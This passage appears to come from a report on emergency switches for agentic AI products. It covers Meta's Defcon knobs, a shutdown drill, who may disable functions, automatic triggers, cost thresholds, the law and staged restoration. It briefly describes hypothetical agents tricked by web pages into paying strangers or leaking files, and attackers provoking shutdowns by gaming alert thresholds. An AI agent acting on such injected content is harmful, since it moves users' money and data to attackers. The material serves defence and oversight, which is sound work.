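Meta also tests its staff by having them regularly role-play an emergency, in which they decide which level to use and go through the steps. Each level has a short summary of what users will lose, which also helps staff who answer press questions. Operators can change the knobs with a simple command-line tool that depends on few other systems, so it should still work during a partial outage.

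Defcon is good evidence that a company can regularly test grouped switches on a large live product, but weaker evidence about safety switches, because it only has to reduce load by roughly the right amount. The site may still avoid an outage if a knob fails on 5% of servers, but a safety switch that fails for 5% of 10,000 agents leaves 500 of them acting. At 6 tool calls a minute each, those agents would make 3,000 calls a minute.

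### Keeping old switches in working order

A switch that passed its test last year may no longer work, because the software around it has changed. Meza and colleagues report that the effect of a knob can drift over time, so every team has to test its knobs at least every three months. Automated tests can detect a drop in performance, but an engineer still has to find the cause.

Each Defcon knob has a unique name and a team on call for it. This matters because the person who wrote a switch may have left the company by the time someone needs it. Maintaining switches also competes with work on new features. Meta holds monthly meetings where teams present their Defcon work to a senior manager, and recruits enthusiasts to promote it in their own parts of the company.

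Hodgson's advice to delete release flags after a week or two does not apply to kill switches, which may have to stay for years. A provider therefore needs to label each flag as temporary or permanent. When a temporary flag expires, engineers should delete the flag and any code that is no longer needed. For each permanent switch, the provider should record the owner, the fallback and the date of the last successful test. If a switch has gone 90 days without a successful test, the system should alert its owner.

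Switch values also need clear names. In Defcon, enabling a knob disables a feature, while in the sample program at the beginning, "true" makes the browser available. An operator who works with both kinds of switch could easily choose the wrong value under pressure. "Allow" and "block" are clearer than "on" and "off".

### A drill for advice mode

The following drill tests the fictional assistant's advice mode, which turns off email, payments, computer use and memory but keeps chat. The numbers are examples that a provider should adjust to the harm its agents could do.

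1. Engineers start 200 agent tasks on live servers, using test accounts, test mailboxes and an imitation shop. Some agents are about to pay, some have sub-agents, and some are waiting for approval. Another 20 tasks are due to start within ten minutes.
2. They disconnect two of the servers from the flag service. They also run 1,000 ordinary chat requests, both before and after the switch, for comparison.
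3. They send a realistic alert to the staff on call, who do not know the time of the drill. The staff have to activate advice mode for the test accounts with the emergency tool, because the usual dashboard is unavailable.
4. Advice mode stays on for 30 minutes. The staff then restore normal operation in groups of 20 agents.

| Measure | Pass |
|---|---|
| Time from the alert to the flip | Under 10 minutes |
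| Last forbidden action to reach a test mailbox or the imitation shop | Within 60 seconds of the flip, or 5 minutes for the disconnected servers |
| Agents and sub-agents already running | All stopped or paused, with a record of every completed action |
| Scheduled tasks | None starts an agent, and all 20 users get a reminder |
| Chat | The share of successful answers falls by no more than one percentage point |
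| Messages to users | All correctly state what the agent finished and what remains |
| Restoration | No duplicate purchases, no overload and no changed user settings |

The drill fails if any row fails, so one payment that arrives 20 minutes late fails it even if the average is good. The test mailboxes and shop are the decisive evidence, since the dashboard may be wrong about disconnected servers.

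At least once a year, the engineers should also block the automatic stop without telling the staff on call. The staff pass if they notice and stop the agents by hand. This drill would test for the confusion that followed the failed stop at OpenAI.

The provider can run the drill on test accounts every month, and engineers should repeat it after any major change to the orchestrator or the tools. The provider can then try the mode on a small share of real users. Testing it on everyone, as Meta does, is harder with agents because it interrupts real work. A short test at a quiet hour, with advance notice and agents that pause and resume, would still show whether the system can stop its full load.

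If all 200 test agents stop, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 150 of 10,000 real agents would keep running. The provider would need about 3,000 test runs without a failure to lower that upper limit to 0.1%, or 10 agents, and the limit would apply only to the kinds of task included in the drill.

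## Who should hold the switches, and when should functions be turned off and restored?

A provider has to decide who may turn off an agentic function and on what evidence. Three parties can usually do so: the provider that runs the product, the administrator who manages it for a company or school, and the user who gives the agent its tasks.

| Party | Reach of the switch | Faults this party is likely to notice first | Main weakness |
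|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Every customer of its own products | Faults that appear in many accounts at once | Loses money whenever it turns something off |
| Administrator | One organisation | Harm to the organisation's own data or customers | Cannot see what is happening elsewhere |
| User | The user's own tasks | An agent doing something nobody asked for | May be asleep or away |

Suppose a school's administrator discovers that web pages can trick the agent into paying strangers. She can protect the school's 900 staff immediately by turning off the payment function, but every other customer remains exposed until the provider acts. Administrators therefore need a fast way to report faults to the provider, and they should not have to wait for an answer before turning a function off.

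### An "off" should outrank an "on"

The three parties will sometimes disagree, so the product needs rules for whose settings take precedence. OpenAI lets Codex administrators set requirements, which members cannot relax, and defaults, which members can change. If an administrator turns off computer use through a default, a member can turn it back on until Codex next starts and reapplies the default, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. In an emergency, the administrator should therefore use a requirement. Leaving the setting unconfigured does not ensure that the function is off, because another policy or the product's own default then determines the value.

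*Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the log in which engineers record changes to Codex, describes a useful rule for connected apps. Either an administrator or a member can turn an app off, and neither can override the other's "off". Similarly, Anthropic requires an organisation to enable a Claude feature before its administrators can grant it to particular roles. Chat, memory, web search and code execution have separate settings, so a role can lose memory and keep chat.

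With the provider added, the whole ranking fits on one line:

```
function_on = provider_allows and admin_allows and user_wants
```

Any of the three can turn the function off, and none can turn it on alone.

When a provider turns off a function for safety, it should lock the setting so that administrators can't turn it back on. In April 2026, a fault automatically disabled write actions in some of ChatGPT's connections to other apps, according to IsDown's *Partial Disruption of ChatGPT Workspace Connector Write Actions* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's notice. OpenAI told administrators that they could turn the actions back on by hand while it worked on a repair. That was helpful because the shutdown was a mistake, but after a safety shutdown the same option would let individual administrators undo the provider's decision.

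A requirement also has to reach the member's computer, where Codex keeps a copy of the organisation's policy. If that copy is missing or out of date and Codex cannot download a new one, it fails open and continues without the policy, according to OpenAI. However, a February 2026 entry in *Commit graph* records a change that makes the command-line version fail closed. An administrator can check which behaviour applies by deleting the copy on a test laptop, blocking the download and starting Codex. According to another entry, the checks will not stop a determined person, who could build a version of Codex without them. They are meant for faulty agents and careless members.

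The administrator's switch also depends on the provider's systems. In October 2025, some functions disappeared from ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu workspaces, and others were on even though administrators had turned them off. The problem affected functions including Agent and Memory and lasted about 21 hours, according to IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025). If the harm could be serious, the administrator should also revoke the agent's access in the systems it connects to, such as the company's email system.

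Some settings cover less than their names suggest. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, "Disable new actions" affects only actions that OpenAI or an app developer adds later. The rules for when ChatGPT must ask before using an app apply to conversations but not to workspace agents, whose builders set their own rules. A workspace agent may therefore send email without asking even if an administrator has set email to "Always ask."

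### How many agents have a stop button?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Twenty had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way to stop them, although they act autonomously: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. The researchers did not test the products, so those four may have undocumented stop controls, and some of the 20 may have controls that work badly.

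On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. If one of a company's 30 agents were emailing the wrong customers, the administrator would have to stop the other 29 too, and would probably hesitate. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity Comet, could not easily intervene once a task had started.

Nearly all 30 agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The three companies that make these models could therefore stop most of the agents, though often only by cutting off access to the model.

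### One engineer or two?

Suppose an engineer on call at 3 am sees agents sending customers' private files to an unknown address. If she needs a colleague's approval to shut them off and finding one takes 15 minutes, the 10,000 agents in the earlier example make 900,000 more tool calls in that time.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes a plan for restricting AI models after release. It leaves each company to decide who has the authority to do so, but describes Toyota's Andon cord, which any production-line worker can pull to halt the line. Amazon similarly lets customer-service staff pull a product from sale. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, the head of the security team shuts down a model while the chief executive is asleep, as the company's written plan allows.

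The argument for requiring two people is that one person can misread a graph or believe a caller who claims to be the head of security. An attacker who steals a single engineer's login could turn off agents for every customer.

A good compromise is to let one person turn a function off but require two to turn it back on. A needless shutdown can be reversed, but money an agent sends to a thief may never be recovered. Under this rule, an attacker with one stolen login could interrupt the service but not restore a dangerous function. A second engineer should review each shutdown within, say, 30 minutes, and the function should stay off during the review.

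Drug trials work similarly. O'Brien and colleagues describe how AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly paused Covid-19 trials after participants fell ill. Either the company or an independent safety board could order a pause. Before a trial could restart, the board had to investigate and regulators had to review its recommendation, and one AstraZeneca trial needed approval in five countries.

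If restoration is always that slow, though, engineers will hesitate to use the switch. The provider should let two people restore the function within minutes if they can show that the alert was wrong. One of them should come from outside the team that runs the product.

### Automatic triggers

Software can react within seconds at any hour. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic action where people would be too slow or the harm would be irreversible, and manual switches for problems that monitoring misses. They also suggest low thresholds for mild responses and high thresholds for severe ones.

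Pausing a single task and turning off a function for everyone need different thresholds because most alerts about rare events are false. Suppose a product runs a million agent tasks a day and attackers have taken over ten of them. If a detector catches nine of the ten but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless tasks, it raises about 1,009 alerts a day, of which about 1,000 are false. Pausing each flagged task is still reasonable, since it delays about 1,000 people by a few minutes. Turning off the function for everyone after a single alert would keep it off nearly all the time.

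The provider could instead turn the function off automatically after 20 alerts in ten minutes. The detector produces about seven false alerts every ten minutes on average, and if they are independent, 20 would occur by chance only about twice a year. They may not be independent, because a layout change on a popular website could trigger false alerts in hundreds of tasks at once. The nine real alerts would also be too few to reach the threshold, so a person must be able to turn the function off after fewer alerts.

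Someone who knows the threshold can also provoke a shutdown. A blackmailer or a competitor could open 20 accounts and give each agent a page that looks like an attack. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, the company cuts off all but its essential customers when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. A group with enough accounts could easily trigger this cutoff by giving good answers bad marks.

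That trigger would also be slow. In the scenario, 15% of answers are wrong during the first hour, but people see only a tenth of all answers because software reads the rest. If the 3% refers to all answers, users could mark at most 1.5%, and the trigger would not go off until about 30% of answers were wrong.

A provider can give attackers less reason to provoke an automatic response by limiting that response to the affected tool and accounts, and by giving less weight to alerts from new accounts. For a wider response, the software can put the product into supervised mode and page a person, who decides whether to go further. Attackers can also space out their actions to stay below any threshold, which is another reason to have people monitor the product.

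### What users lost on 11 November

At 22:50 UTC on 11 November 2026, OpenAI reported that users could not start new runs of ChatGPT workspace agents. The problem lasted 9 hours 42 minutes, according to APIStatus.watch's *OpenAI outage* (2026), which copies notices from OpenAI's status page. A typical OpenAI incident in the preceding 90 days lasted 1 hour 34 minutes.

The outage lasted from 5:50 pm to 3:32 am in New York, but in Tokyo it ran from 7:50 am to 5:32 pm, a whole working day. A Tokyo team that uses an agent to sort customers' requests every morning would have had to sort them by hand or leave them until Thursday evening. The timeline contains no update between the first notice and the last, so the team could not have known whether to wait.

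OpenAI gave no cause, and nothing in the notices suggests that it turned the agents off for safety. The notices do not cover chat or runs already under way. But for users, the effect was the same as the first step of an emergency stop, in which the operator refuses new runs. A real emergency stop would disrupt users more because it would also interrupt work in progress.

A provider can use an outage to estimate what a deliberate shutdown would cost. For example, if the shutdown would prevent 400,000 runs and each lost run would cost a customer $5 in time, the total would be $2 million.

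### When is the risk high enough?

Let C be the cost of the shutdown, L the loss if the feared harm occurs, p the probability that it will, and e the share of the loss that the switch would prevent. The expected losses are:

```
leave on:    p × L
switch off:  C + p × L × (1 − e)
```

Turning a function off is cheaper than leaving it on when p is greater than C / (L × e), where p is the chance of an attack, C is the cost of turning the function off, L is the loss the attack would cause, and e is the share of that loss the switch would prevent. Suppose C is $2 million and L is $100 million, because attackers could use the agents to steal from thousands of customers. If e is 0.5, because some thefts would happen before the switch takes effect, the threshold is 4%. The provider should turn the function off if it thinks the chance of an attack is higher than that.

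The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Switch off above |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The harm would cost $1 billion | 0.4% |
| The harm would cost $3 million | Never, since the result is over 100% |
| The switch prevents only a tenth of the harm | 20% |
| The provider counts only the $10 million it would have to pay itself | 40% |

The last row describes a conflict of interest. The provider bears much of the cost of a shutdown, while strangers may bear most of the harm if the function stays on, so a provider that considers only its own finances will act too late.

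A 4% threshold also means accepting many false alarms, because on average 24 of every 25 shutdowns at that probability will be unnecessary. If managers treat each one as a mistake, engineers will learn to delay shutdowns.

Milder measures have their own thresholds. If supervised mode costs $500,000 and prevents 40% of the harm, it is worth using when the probability of harm is above 1.25%. Turning the function off completely costs another $1.5 million but prevents only another 10% of the harm. With supervised mode available, the threshold for turning the function off therefore rises from 4% to 15%.

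The calculation is least reliable when the harm is irreversible. Money can't bring back someone who has died or make published medical records private again. Comparing averages also makes sense only for a company that will face many similar decisions, and one severe incident could put it out of business. For harms like these, the provider should decide in advance to turn the function off on credible evidence alone, without any calculation. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for research runs takes a similar approach.

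The other difficulty is that nobody knows the probability p during an incident. One engineer may guess 1% and another 10%, which lead to opposite decisions. It is easier to judge whether the evidence is good enough to be confident that p is below 4%, and it usually isn't when nobody understands the fault yet.

A short shutdown can also buy time to investigate. Suppose the engineers estimate a 3% chance of harm, too low to justify a shutdown that costs $2 million. If an hour without the function costs $200,000 and half the harm would come in that hour, a one-hour shutdown prevents an expected loss of $750,000. They should turn the function off for an hour and then decide again with better information.

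### Restrictions short of a shutdown

O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of restriction. A company can block or favour particular users, limit how often people use the model, restrict its capabilities or features, prohibit certain uses, or shut the model down. The paper is from 2023, before most of today's agent products, but several of its examples are switches for agentic functions, including smaller context windows, sessions that reset after a set number of prompts, and limits on tools, web browsing and a model giving itself new sub-goals.

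Companies can combine these measures. A provider could remove tool use for most customers but leave it on for a hospital that has no substitute. However, attackers could break into exempt accounts, so the company in one of the paper's scenarios grants no exemptions. O'Brien and colleagues recommend working with customers like the hospital beforehand to arrange fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

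They also expect companies to be reluctant to restrict their products, because customers may leave for a competitor that has the same fault and does nothing about it. Their proposals include contracts that expressly allow restrictions, and exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that a provider isn't under pressure to restore something dangerous. Companies could also share the losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. The paper offers no evidence of how well any of this works for AI, and its scenarios are invented. It also excludes models that people can download.

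### What the law requires

The main laws and standards deal with whole systems or models. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. High-risk uses include sorting job applications and assessing creditworthiness, so an ordinary chat assistant is not normally covered. Article 20 requires providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that break the rules. For general-purpose models, Article 93 allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

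The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Its playbook, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, includes recommendations for organisations that intend to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" that do not perform as intended. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers of frontier models to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to report them to the state. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

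None of these texts requires a provider to build separate switches for browsing, payments or memory. A provider with a duty to stop a system could comply by shutting down the whole service. Function switches may still help with compliance, because an agent that pauses between tool calls and records what it has done is closer to a "safe state" than one that stops halfway through a payment.

Customers may have their own duties. O'Brien and colleagues point out that US rules already require healthcare organisations and financial firms to plan for security incidents. A clinic that uses an agent could include in that plan the agent's switch and the person who may use it.

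### Bringing a function back

Suppose the provider has turned off payments because web pages could trick the assistant into paying strangers. Before the provider restores payments for anyone, its engineers should be able to explain how the pages tricked the assistant, repeat the attack on the old version and show that it fails on the new one. A lack of new thefts while payments are off doesn't show that the fix works, because the assistant can't pay anyone. OpenAI's failed first fix in July 2026 shows why the explanation has to come first.

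O'Brien and colleagues call for extensive testing before a company restores a model, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, and for withdrawing the model permanently if no reliable fix exists. They also want the company to find out why its original checks missed the problem, since the same gap may otherwise let another fault through.

The provider can then restore payments in stages. The numbers below are examples.

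| Stage | Who can use payments | Limit per payment | Move on after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test accounts in an imitation shop | None | 3,000 attempted attacks, none successful |
| 2 | Staff and volunteers | £20 | 30,000 tasks without the fault |
| 3 | 10% of users | £100 | 300,000 tasks without the fault |
| 4 | Everyone | £500 | |

Each stage ends after a set number of tasks because a quiet week may contain very few. If the fault affects one task in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including it, and a trial of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. Monitoring must also be able to recognise the fault. Attackers may ignore a small group and wait until everyone has payments again, so the deliberate attacks in stage 1 are better evidence than a lack of trouble in stage 2.

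At every stage, the provider removes only its own block. Payments stay off wherever an administrator or user has turned them off, even if they did so during the incident.

The provider should also write down, before stage 2, what would make it turn payments off again:

- If a web page causes even one payment, payments go off for everyone and the provider returns to stage 1.
- If complaints about payments reach twice their normal rate, no new users get the function until someone has explained the increase.
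- If the monitoring stops working for ten minutes, payments go off until it is back.

Any engineer on call should be able to act on these conditions alone. If the same fault sends payments back to stage 1 twice, the provider should probably stop patching the function and redesign it.
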